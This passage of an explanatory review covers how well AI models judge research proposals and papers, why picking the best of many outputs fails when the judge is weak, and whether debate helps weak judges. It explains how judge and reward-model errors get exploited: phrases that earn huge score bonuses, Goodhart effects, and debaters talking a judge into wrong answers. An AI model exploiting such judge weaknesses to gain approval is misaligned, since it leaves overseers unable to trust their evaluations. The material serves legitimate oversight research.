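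Heavy filtering was therefore necessary, but it leaves only the pairs where somebody found the choice clear. A team choosing among 20 decent proposals would mostly face pairs that are closer in quality. Experienced researchers working quickly could not agree with each other on those, so this method can't show whether a model chooses well between them.

### Most models were close to guessing

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, mostly at their highest reasoning setting, and showed them every pair in both orders. Fable 5 scored 60%, Kimi K3 59% and Grok 4.5 58%. The average was 52%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, at 41%. Newer or generally more capable models didn't reliably score higher. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, scored 56%, while Opus 5, released nine months later, scored 51%.

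Each of these scores has a margin of error of about 10 points. If all 19 models had chosen by coin toss, the expected top score would have been about 60%, so Fable 5's headline result is weak evidence of skill by itself.

Other results make luck a less likely explanation. Fable 5 improved from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version where it scored one proposal at a time. No other model improved in both versions. On the 74 pairs from different questions, Fable 5 reached 69% when it could see the questions, against an estimated 76% for people.

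Baig and colleagues point out that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance, though they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. A model that guessed on all 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so a single low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model judges research poorly. But the two results suggest that skill at other work doesn't automatically carry over to this task.

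The models did worst on the 18 pairs of proposals for the same question, where Fable 5 scored 31%. The instructions told judges to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, because all of them answered it well enough. The models received this instruction but often didn't follow it. On same-question pairs, 42% of their written justifications rested on how well the proposals answered the question, compared with 5% on the other pairs. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on same-question pairs by an average of 17 points. Fable 5's score rose to 47%, which is still no better than guessing. On pairs from different questions, hiding the questions lowered its score from 69% to 61%, so the 69% is not very reliable either.

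Baig and colleagues also had the five models judge which proposal in each pair was more important, easier to complete or more novel. The researchers tended to prefer the proposals that the models rated more novel, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.51. The models' own choices followed their judgements of importance, which had little to do with the researchers' preferences, and hardly followed novelty. The models seem to detect a quality these researchers valued but give it too little weight. A prompt to favour novelty might raise their scores, but it would fit them to the preferences of ten people.

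The wording of the task also mattered. In the main test, models predicted a particular researcher's preference. When Baig and colleagues asked for the models' own opinions instead, Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62% and Sonnet 5's fell from 52% to 46%. With so few pairs, some of this is noise, and it would be unwise to rank models by their TASTE scores.

### How far to trust the comparison with people

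One researcher supplied about 40% of the labels, and four proposals each appear in ten pairs. On the 52 pairs without those four proposals, Fable 5 scored 62% and people about 70%, but with so few pairs, a gap of that size could be due to chance. Errors in the labels don't fully explain the models' poor results, because Fable 5 scored only 64% on the 63 pairs where most of the outside opinions supported the label.

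Readers of the Baig and colleagues post on the forum LessWrong objected that the comparison was unfair because the researchers had talked to each other before settling on their labels, and the models had not. A co-author replied that a reasoning model should be able to use its thinking time better than a script that makes it imitate a discussion. But he accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. This concession is substantial because the researchers agreed so little before they talked that a lone researcher working at the same speed might well do no better than Fable 5.

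Another reader thought that neither the researchers nor the models had been given a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. The models produced short responses and could not search the web to check whether somebody had already done the work. A funder or a lab would presumably spend longer assessing a project that will occupy two people for four months. Nobody knows whether the researchers would agree more with each other if they had more time, or whether models with search tools would then agree with them.

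Baig and colleagues describe a small trial that illustrates how unreliable quick human verdicts can be. In December 2025 they had a model write 40 proposals, chose the two they liked best, and entered them anonymously in a selection round for the Fellows Program. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last. Nobody noticed that a model had written them. The model's best work was therefore middling at most, but the team had also picked the last-placed proposal as one of the best two of 40.

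In another test, researchers compared human-written proposals with a model's and preferred each about half the time. The researchers also agreed with each other only about half the time, so the even split doesn't establish that the proposals were equally good. If judges can't tell good proposals from bad, they will prefer each set about half the time even when one is much better.

### Judging research by what happened next

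All the TASTE labels are preferences about research that nobody has carried out. Several other studies instead use a later event as the standard, and each has weaknesses.

*TastyBench* compares a model's ranking of papers with a ranking based on citations. It started from 200 papers on reinforcement learning for language models, published between January and March 2024, and kept the 38 that proposed improvements to algorithms for mathematics, coding and reasoning. The true ranking was by average citations per month over the first 15 months. The judge model read a summary of each paper's approach, without results, and repeatedly chose the better of two. A program used these choices to rank the papers by Elo rating, which is also used to rank chess players.

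In *TastyBench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the full introduction and methods of each paper, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the true ranking by citation speed. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, this means it would pick the faster-cited of two papers about two times in three. This probably overstates the model's ability, since introductions often discuss the results. The papers had also been public for about a year when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, so it may have recognised some of the famous ones. *TastyBench* concluded that models didn't have superhuman taste, but that it was risky to call their taste worse than human.

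Such a claim would need a human score for comparison. A commenter on the same post, which also appeared as *LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste*, asked whether a human researcher could do well on the measure. The commenter suggested taking a model whose training data ended just after the publication of DiffPure, a defence against attacks on image classifiers, and asking it how to beat the defence. Researchers could then compare its answer with DiffAttack, an attack that later worked. This test would reward finding something that works, whereas citations also reward fashionable topics and well-known authors. *TastyBench* included only papers with at least 20 citations, so it also could not test whether models recognise unpromising ideas.

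In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a whole community's later work as the standard. They gave six models the literature up to 2025 in four research areas, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and measured how closely these matched what the same communities published in 2026. The proposals matched the communities' broad directions but were much further from their concrete approaches. This tests how well models generate their own ideas, which isn't quite the same as judging other people's. It also counts a good idea as a miss if nobody pursued it.

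The most direct way to test research ideas is to carry them out, as Si, Hashimoto and Yang did in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025). They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers in natural language processing an idea written by either an expert or a model. Each researcher spent over 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. In an earlier study, reviewers who saw only the written ideas had rated the models' ideas as more novel than the experts'. After execution, the models' ideas fell significantly more than the human ideas in scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The models' lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

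This is a serious problem for any benchmark built on preferences between unexecuted proposals. Reviewers had overrated the models' ideas in particular, and every proposal in TASTE was written by a model. A judge trained to agree with such reviewers could learn to give high scores to whatever misled them. However, the study is limited because the ideas came from a 2024 model, the sample was small, and the final scores were still human ratings, though of finished work.

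*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested judges against the results of published experiments instead of human ratings. A judge saw two ideas for the same goal, such as two ways of getting past a model's safeguards, and predicted which had done better on a set of benchmarks. On ideas in natural language processing, 25 human experts were right 48.9% of the time. Leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, also did no better than guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and given a search tool for papers scored 64.4%, and 77% on the full test set of 1,585 pairs.

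If experts are no better than chance at predicting which of two methods will win, agreement with experts is a poor target on such questions. But the result covers only published methods scored on existing benchmarks, and it doesn't show whether either method was worth inventing.

### Running experiments and choosing questions

Models look much stronger when they can test their ideas. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) tested what he calls experimental taste on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model being tested designed the experiments, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran them and reported the results. The model then decided what to try next, until it had used 40 hours on an H100 chip or 120 hours had passed. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to attempt the same problems and used their best attempt on each as the baseline.

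The multiplier compares how much computation the expert and another researcher need to reach the expert's score, so a researcher who needs half as much as the expert has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, which means it needed about 43% of the expert's computation, and each run cost roughly a thirtieth as much. The margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but all of it is above the human baseline.

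This is real evidence of judgement, because each experiment has an objective result and a wasteful model runs out of budget. But it is a more forgiving test than choosing between two written proposals, because a model that misjudges its first idea can see the poor result and change course. Sherburn also chose the problems and how to score them, so TasteVal doesn't measure whether models can choose interesting problems, which he counts as part of research taste.

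*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) suggests that this omission matters. It compares models' ideas in political economy with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions.

TASTE doesn't fit well with the idea that models are good at designing research but bad at choosing questions. Fable 5 was much more accurate when the two proposals addressed different questions than when they were rival answers to the same one, even though choosing between different questions depends partly on which matters more. Its fixation on the wording of the question may explain this, and 18 pairs are too few to settle the matter. Across the studies, models do seem to do better when they can test an idea, or learn from thousands of past results, than when they must judge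 a page of text.

### Reviewing finished papers

A finished paper gives the judge more evidence than a proposal does, because it includes results. Conference decisions also provide thousands of ready-made labels, but those decisions are inconsistent. In 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, had two committees independently review the same 882 papers. The committees reached different decisions on 23% of them. Most of their agreement was on rejections, and each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

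Lu, Lu and colleagues used this experiment as the human baseline in *The AI Scientist* (2024), which describes an early system for writing papers automatically. They had GPT-4o review 500 papers submitted to another conference, ICLR 2022, and compared its decisions with the conference's. Its balanced accuracy was 65%, against 66% for a human committee predicting another committee's decisions. GPT-4o accepted more of the rejected papers (31%, against 17% for the human committee) and rejected fewer of the accepted ones (39%, against 52%).

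GPT-4o was therefore about as good as a second committee at predicting a decision that depended partly on luck, which is a low bar. The reviews and decisions had also been public since early 2022, so some may have been in its training data. The overall score understates how much the higher rate of false positives matters for automated research, because an AI system can keep writing papers until the reviewer accepts one, whereas a conference receives a limited number of human papers. GPT-4o is also old by now, and a current model might be stricter or more accurate.

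Agreement with a committee is an odd measure of whether a paper is right, because reviewers reject sound papers for being dull and accept exciting ones with errors that nobody checked. A more useful label for automated research would be whether the method could have answered the research question. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built SoundnessBench around this criterion, using 1,099 real research proposals with labels derived from reviewers. For 327 of the proposals, they also collected the opinions of experts who saw only the proposal. These opinions matter because a reviewer who has seen the results can find flaws that no judge, human or model, could have spotted in the proposal.

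### Teaching a model taste

The easiest way to teach a model somebody's taste is to put examples in the prompt. Baig and colleagues gave models the researchers' scores and comments on other proposals, and the results were mixed. With both the examples and the scoring instructions, Kimi K3's score rose from 59% to 66%, the best in the study, but Opus 5's fell from 51% to 41%. The scoring instructions alone often helped more, raising Fable 5's score from 46% to 60%, for example.

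The models' explanations suggest why examples didn't help more. One explanation described a researcher who usually gave a 3, disliked projects built on synthetic data and sometimes rewarded work on real security flaws. The model then checked the new proposals for those features. This might predict that researcher's scores fairly well, but it would be no use for judging a kind of project the researcher had never seen.

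Training on many more examples can work when the examples have objective outcomes, as Wen and colleagues showed with benchmark results. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong et al., 2026) uses citations as labels, which are also plentiful. But a model trained on citations would learn partly what is popular, and a lab that used it to pick projects would probably do more of what everyone else was already doing.

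The important question for AI safety is whether taste learned on problems with clear scores carries over to problems without them. Replying for Baig and colleagues in the discussion of TASTE, one author predicted that labs would build many benchmarks with clear scores and that models would become much better at them, but he was uncertain how far this would transfer.

According to Sherburn, the compute multiplier of leading models on TasteVal has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores on the same tasks have risen more steadily, doubling about every 14.6 months. The recent acceleration is therefore in how quickly models reach a good result, while the quality of their results has kept improving at a steadier rate. On TASTE, by contrast, models released between October 2025 and July 2026 show no clear improvement.

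## Why picking the best of many outputs fails when the judge is weak

A lab whose judge is often wrong might try to compensate by asking a model for a hundred research proposals instead of one and keeping the proposal the judge rates highest. How much this helps depends on how often the model produces good proposals and what kind of mistakes the judge makes.

### Accepting or rejecting outputs one at a time

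Suppose a share p of outputs is good, and the judge accepts good outputs at rate t and bad ones at rate f. The share of accepted outputs that are good is then

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 5% of a model's proposals are good, and the judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, it accepts 45 of the 50 good ones and 190 of the 950 bad ones. Only 45 of the 235 accepted proposals, or about 19%, are good.

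The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. If the lab generates N proposals and picks at random among those the judge accepts, Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, shows that its chance of getting a good one is the share above multiplied by the chance that the judge accepts anything:

| Proposals generated | At least one is good | Judge accepts at least one | Chosen proposal is good |
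|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 24% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 93% | 18% |
| 100 | 99% | nearly 100% | 19% |

A hundred proposals almost certainly include a good one, but a weak judge is hardly more likely to pick a good one from a hundred than from ten.

Getting past this ceiling requires reducing false positives. Cutting f from 20% to 2% would raise the share of accepted proposals that are good to 70%. Accepting every good proposal while f stayed at 20% would raise it only to 21%. The reluctance to reject that Jain and colleagues found in model judges is therefore a serious fault when good outputs are rare.

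Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how a weak judge limits the gains from repeated attempts at coding tasks. A short test suite served as the judge, and a longer one showed which accepted programs worked. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often, so some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. False positives also became more common as attempts increased, because the models solved the easy tasks early and kept retrying the hard ones. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison.

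Iyengar later confirmed on three coding benchmarks that f, the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, tends to rise with the ability of the model writing the code. Stronger models write fewer wrong programs, but those they do write are harder to catch, presumably because they are closer to being right. So a lab can't assume that a judge's error rates will stay the same when it upgrades the model being judged.

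### Choosing the highest score

Many judges give scores, and the lab keeps the output with the highest one. Suppose that scores and true quality both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, where 0 means that the scores carry no information and 1 means that they are perfect. If both are measured in standard deviations from their averages, an output with score s has an expected quality of r × s. The expected quality of the winner is therefore

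r × (expected maximum of N standard normal draws)

Under the same assumptions, r can be worked out from how often the judge picks the better of two random outputs:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

An accuracy of 60%, Fable 5's score on TASTE, gives an r of about 0.31. An accuracy of 77%, the estimated human agreement on the same test, gives about 0.75. The table shows how far above average the winner would be, in standard deviations of quality:

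| Outputs (N) | Expected maximum | Gain if r = 0.31 | Gain if r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.48 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.78 | 1.88 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.00 | 2.43 |

Given 100 proposals, the weaker judge would typically pick one about as good as the 22nd-best, and the better judge one about as good as the third-best. The better judge also gains more from choosing among 10 proposals than the weaker one does from choosing among 1,000.

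These numbers are only an illustration. TASTE's filtered pairs probably make judges look more accurate than ordinary pairs would. Its labels are also an imperfect measure of quality, and errors in them can make a judge look less accurate than it is.

The winner's true quality will usually be lower than its score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for a score that equals true quality plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, the share of a score's lead over the average that reflects real quality is the variance of quality divided by the variance of the score. This ratio equals r², where r is the correlation between score and quality. With r = 0.31, a proposal that scores ten points above average is on average only about one point better. They call this effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that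 a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The effect makes the gain from drawing more outputs smaller than it looks, but it never makes the expected result worse.

### A judge can look better than it chooses

A judge's ability to pick the best output depends on how well its scores correlate with quality among outputs competing for the same job. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores across all the answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, so the 0.47 partly reflects GPT-5's ability to recognise which prompts tended to receive good answers, which doesn't help it choose between four answers to one prompt.

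Choosing GPT-5's top-scored answer captured 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one. In the bell-curve model, this percentage should equal the correlation within prompts. The five judges that Landesberg compared on a separate sample of 500 prompts fit that prediction well:

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain captured |
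|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

GPT-5.2's result suggests that some judges are already quite good at this kind of choice, at least if the reference scores are a fair measure of quality. But the task was choosing between chatbot answers, and Fable 5's score on TASTE is a reason not to assume the same r for research proposals.

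Including obviously bad outputs in a test makes it overstate the judge's ability even more. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the model was no better at choosing between the decent answers.

Ties were another reason for GPT-5's poor result. It could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and at least two answers shared the top score on 99% of prompts. A best-of-N judge that often ties its top answers works much like an accept-or-reject judge. Iyengar shows that as N grows, the chance that the winner is good approaches the share of good outputs among those with the top score.

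Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers, instead of scoring each separately, removed most of the ties. On 7,000 pairs, this raised the share of the possible gain captured from 21% to 61%, though part of the increase came from 500 very easy pairs. But when Landesberg had GPT-5 compare all four answers to a prompt with one another, the comparisons captured 69% of the gain, while separate scores captured 80%. GPT-4.1-mini also did worse with comparisons, capturing 12% compared with 26% for separate scores. These last two tests used only 40 and 100 prompts, so they don't settle which format is better, but they show that success on pairs may not carry over to larger sets.

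### Errors that grow faster than quality

The bell-curve model assumes that huge errors are extremely rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as the sizes of insurance claims, extreme values are much more common. If a judge's errors are heavy-tailed, an extremely high score is more likely to come from a huge error than from exceptional work.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves what happens when a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, and only outputs scoring above a threshold are kept. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, then as the threshold rises without limit, the average quality of the outputs kept falls back to the average of all outputs, so selection gains nothing. If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the outputs kept grows without limit.

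A crude example shows how the gain can rise and then fall. Take the better judge above, with r = 0.75, but suppose that one proposal in 1,000 contains a phrase that earns an enormous bonus. The size of the bonus is random and unrelated to quality, and any proposal with the phrase beats every proposal without it. With 10 proposals, the phrase will probably not appear, and the expected gain is 1.14 standard deviations. With 100, the expected gain is 1.70, and the phrase is still likely to be absent, so a test of this size would probably miss the problem. With 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one proposal contains the phrase, and the expected gain falls to 0.89. With 10,000, it is practically zero.

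Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, which are language models trained on people's preferences to output a single score. The scores of ordinary text looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for text with unusually high scores, but found nothing extreme enough to cause the failure in their theorem. The search was far from exhaustive and the models were small, so these results are mildly reassuring at best.

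Even with light-tailed errors, selection can fail if the size of the error depends on the quality of the work. In one of their counterexamples, the judge scores very good and very bad outputs exactly right but makes large, normally distributed errors on middling ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, but nearly all of the very highest scores go to middling outputs, so strict selection again gains nothing. A real judge might behave like this if it scored excellent work accurately but sometimes scored competent-looking slop even higher.

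### From Gao's curves to later measurements

Gao and colleagues had already seen such a fall in experiments. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human raters, and they trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences. They then used a smaller model to choose the best of up to 60,000 responses. The gold score of the chosen response first rose and then fell, following

gain = d(α − βd), where d² = log N − (N − 1)/N

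The constants α and β depend on the judge. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), and beyond that point extra responses reduce it. Independent, normally distributed noise could never cause such a fall, so Gao and colleagues concluded that some other kind of error was involved. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depended on the quality of the responses.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and varied the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With the best value of N chosen for each judge, up to 8,192, the gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By this rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the maximum gain by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fits some of the data equally well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but the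 gain clearly grows very slowly.

The theory also explains why generating more outputs without improving the judge can be pointless. The amount of selection and the judge's training data each limit the gain, and the lower limit applies. Once the training data is the bottleneck, choosing from more outputs mostly selects for the judge's errors.

### Mistakes that the outputs share

Choosing among a hundred proposals also helps less if they all have the same flaw. If every proposal for the web-page filter would test the filter on the same pages used to tune it, even a perfect judge can only pick the best of the flawed proposals.

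In an example from Iyengar, Llama-3-8B solved the average maths problem on 27% of its attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct solution 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model, Gemma-7B, would not help much, since it struggled with mostly the same problems. Judges share blind spots too. A third of the wrong answers on the MATH-500 benchmark fooled at least six of eight model judges.

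Training a model on the judge's verdicts also makes its outputs more likely to share flaws that the judge misses.

### Three ways of using a judge

*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced JETTS, a benchmark that tests judges on three run-time jobs. It paired ten open judges (7 to 70 billion parameters) with eight models that solved mathematics problems, wrote code or followed instructions.

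In reranking, each judge chose from ten outputs. One was the "greedy" output, which a model produces by always taking its most likely next word or part of a word, and the others were random samples. A score of 0 meant the judge did as well as always taking the greedy output, and 1 meant it always found the best of the ten. The best judge averaged only 0.18, and four of the ten judges scored below zero. Reranking helped most with following instructions and usually made results on code worse. On two mathematics benchmarks, no judge reliably beat taking the most common answer.

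In step-level search, the judge ranked ten unfinished solutions after each new line and kept the best five. This could in principle stop a mistake early, but the best judge scored 0.14. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to score steps in mathematical reasoning reached 0.20.

In the third job, the judge wrote a critique and the first model used it to revise its answer, up to nine times. On average, this wasn't worthwhile with any of the six judges that could write critiques. Zhou and colleagues found that judges often praised a wrong solution for being easy to follow. The judges also criticized the style of correct solutions, and the revision sometimes turned a right answer into a wrong one.

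These judges are old, so their scores are weak evidence about the best current ones. Comparing the results with those from RewardBench, an ordinary judge benchmark, is more useful. On RewardBench, the 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Critic was only four points less accurate than the 70-billion version, but in JETTS reranking the smaller one scored 0.04 and the larger one 0.18. RewardBench often pairs answers from different models, so differences in style can reveal the better one, whereas JETTS takes all ten outputs from the same model. On mathematics, judges about a tenth the size of the model they were judging made results worse on average, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to supervise a strong model with a much weaker one.

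### What a weak judge is still good for

A weak judge is still useful if its errors are well-behaved. Even with r = 0.31, choosing from ten outputs gives an expected gain of about half a standard deviation, and extra outputs may take very little compute. The accept-or-reject judge in the first example raised the share of good proposals from 5% to 19%. A researcher who read only the accepted proposals would find a good one in about every five instead of every 20, but would miss one good proposal in ten.

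Acting on the judge's choice without reading it is riskier. If only 19% of its choices are good, the lab would get about four bad proposals for every good one. It would benefit overall only if the loss from a bad proposal were less than about a quarter of the gain from a good one.

### Spending more on the judge

The lab could instead spend its computation on raising r. A cheap way is to have the judge score each output several times and take the average. If two scores that the judge gives to the same output have a correlation of ρ, averaging k scores changes r to

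r / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

For example, with r = 0.31 and ρ = 0.7, averaging five scores raises r to 0.36, and averaging unlimited scores would raise it only to 0.37. The improvement is small because repetition does not remove the judge's bias, as *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) also concludes. With unlimited scores, the expected gain from picking the best of 100 proposals would rise from 0.78 to 0.93 standard deviations, still far below the better judge's 1.88.

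In practice, repeated scoring has helped only modestly. When Landesberg averaged five scores per answer, accuracy rose from 48.4% to 51.4%, and the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%. Rescoring only the top two answers when they were close achieved 87% of that improvement with 23% of the extra calls. In another test, asking the judge to think step by step used about 45 times as many tokens, and accuracy fell from 39% to 35%, though with 300 prompts the drop could be noise. More reasoning seemed to help Fable 5 on TASTE, so the effect probably depends on the judge and the task.

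A majority vote can even make the results worse. Suppose a third of bad proposals fool the judge 60% of the time and the rest never do. A single verdict then accepts 20% of bad proposals, as before. A majority of very many verdicts would accept the whole deceptive third, because most of the verdicts on each one are wrong. It would also accept all the good proposals instead of 90%, but the share of accepted proposals that are good would still fall from 19% to about 14%. Iyengar found that real judges met the condition for such a fall on MATH-500, but not on the science questions in GPQA.

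Changing what the judge checks looks more promising. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compared two ways of judging solutions to Putnam mathematics competition problems. In one, a model voted 16 times on whether the whole solution was valid. In the other, it proposed specific errors and voted 16 times on whether each was real and serious. The target for both was to reject at most 5% of valid solutions. Checking specific errors caught 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and wrongly rejected two of 50 valid ones, while voting on whole solutions caught none of the invalid ones.

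The result for whole-solution voting was zero because at least two of the 100 valid solutions used to set the cut-off had received 16 votes for rejection, so no cut-off could meet the target. Checking specific errors also needs more calls when a solution has several suspected errors. Still, the improvement is large and comes from asking a better question, not merely from repetition. It is unclear whether checking specific errors would work as well for research proposals, since a mathematical error is much easier to pin down than a poor choice of topic.

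Another option is to send uncertain cases to a second judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tried this with cheap language models as the second judge and gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with the cut-offs for uncertainty chosen in hindsight. More expensive models from the same developers added at most 1.7 points, because they repeated many of the same mistakes.

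The best way to split a budget between producing outputs and judging them therefore depends on the case. Iyengar's method measures error rates on a small set of labelled tasks, then chooses the split. Across several mathematics, science and coding benchmarks, it came within 0.8 points of the best split in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points on at least one benchmark. But the method needs tasks with trusted labels, and a lab choosing between research proposals has few of those.

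## When debate helps a judge decide

Debate, like the method that worked on the Putnam problems, points a judge to specific errors. One model defends an answer and another looks for faults in it, which gives a judge who knows less than either model something small and definite to check.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the procedure in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Suppose the team with the web-page filter wants to know whether its experiment shows that the filter works. One debater argues that it does. The other replies that the team tuned the filter on the same pages it used for the test. The judge can then compare two lists of pages instead of assessing the whole experiment. If the debaters disagree about the lists too, they narrow the dispute again until it concerns something the judge can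 see directly.

Proponents of debate hope that lies are easier to refute than to sustain. A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent needs to expose only one. If so, the best way to win is to tell the truth, and a lab could train its models by rewarding the winner.

The 2018 paper supports this with a result from complexity theory. A judge limited to quick checks can confirm that a Sudoku has a solution if somebody supplies one, but can't easily confirm that a player can force a win in a large board game, because a proof would have to cover every possible reply. If two perfect players play the game, though, the judge only has to follow that single game. In the same way, a judge listening to two perfect debaters could settle any question in a class called PSPACE. Most researchers believe this class is much larger than NP, the class of questions that the judge could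 settle from one side's evidence. Real debaters aren't perfect, and real judges can make mistakes at the last step.

In the paper's main experiment, the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from six pixels. It was right 59% of the time with random pixels and 89% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them.

### Who chooses the sides

In assigned-side debate, experimenters give each of two debaters an answer to defend, one right and one wrong. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer unopposed, though the judge can sometimes ask questions. With assigned sides, the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who believed every consultant would score 50%, so this version of consultancy is easy for debate to beat.

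In open consultancy, the model argues for whichever answer it prefers. If it prefers the right answer 84% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it scores 84% but catches none of its errors. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) introduced a matching form of debate, in which one model chooses its answer and the other has to argue against it.

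Proposer-critic debate also doesn't require the opponent to disagree. One model answers, a critic model argues for or against the answer, and the judge decides only whether the answer is right. This format seems closest to what an automated lab would need, since forcing a critic to object to a sound proposal wastes the judge's time.

### Early gains came mostly from hidden text

The first tests used people as debaters, and short debates about a story didn't help judges who hadn't read it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported much better results with models as debaters. The debaters could read the whole story, while the judges saw only the passages they quoted. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88% and model judges' accuracy from 48% to 76%.

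These are large gains, but the debaters gave the judge information it could not get any other way. A judge of research can usually read the proposal or the code, and the hard part is working out whether it is any good.

Kenton and colleagues tested both situations. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater, and the four judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Debate beat assigned-side consultancy on all nine tasks. When the judge couldn't see the source article, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone, except with Gemma 7B. Giving the judge the article worked better than debate.

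When the judge had the same information as the debaters, as in mathematics and logic, the benefit mostly disappeared. GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no statistically significant gain. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with debate than when answering alone. Kenton and colleagues suspect that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions rather than judge debates.

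Debate showed a more useful advantage when the debater chose its own answer, because judges noticed wrong choices much more often than in open consultancy. But they also rejected more right answers, and their overall accuracy was no higher. A lab sorting through mostly bad proposals might still prefer debate, because accepting bad ones causes most of the harm there.

### Two wrong debaters can convince a judge

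Elasky and Nakasako, of Palaestra Research, reported a mostly negative result in February 2026. GPT-5-mini debated with GPT-5-nano as the judge, and Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-4B as the judge, on programming tasks and on the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark. The debaters chose their own answers. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons and better in only one. Showing the judge the answers without any arguments worked at least as well in nearly every case.

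The worst failures came when two models each defended their own solution and both solutions were wrong. On the programming tasks, GPT-5-nano, acting as judge, reached the right verdicts in 11% of these cases after a debate, compared with 62% after the two models had made their cases separately. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident models answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them had to be right.

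The models' debates over whether a solution was correct also often exposed faults in the task itself. The researchers eventually found broken tests in 171 of the benchmark's original 1,140 programming tasks.

The results also hinted that better arguments might help. On the puzzles, the researchers had GPT-5-mini write four versions of each speech and kept the highest-scoring one. In the format with a single proposer, this raised the judge's accuracy after debate from 73% to 80%, while its accuracy after consultancy fell from 78% to 75%.

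### When a critic improves the verdict

Three months later, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found a clear benefit in some cases. They tested proposer-critic debate on 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, a model sees examples of coloured grids changed by a hidden rule and must apply the rule to a new grid. An automatic check showed which answers were right, so the researchers could score the judge's verdicts.

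The proposer and the critic each made two speeches, and neither saw the other's speech from the same round. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended the same answer alone.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which, like balanced accuracy, penalises a judge for simply accepting everything. It starts with F1, a measure of how well the judge picks out one kind of answer. For wrong answers,

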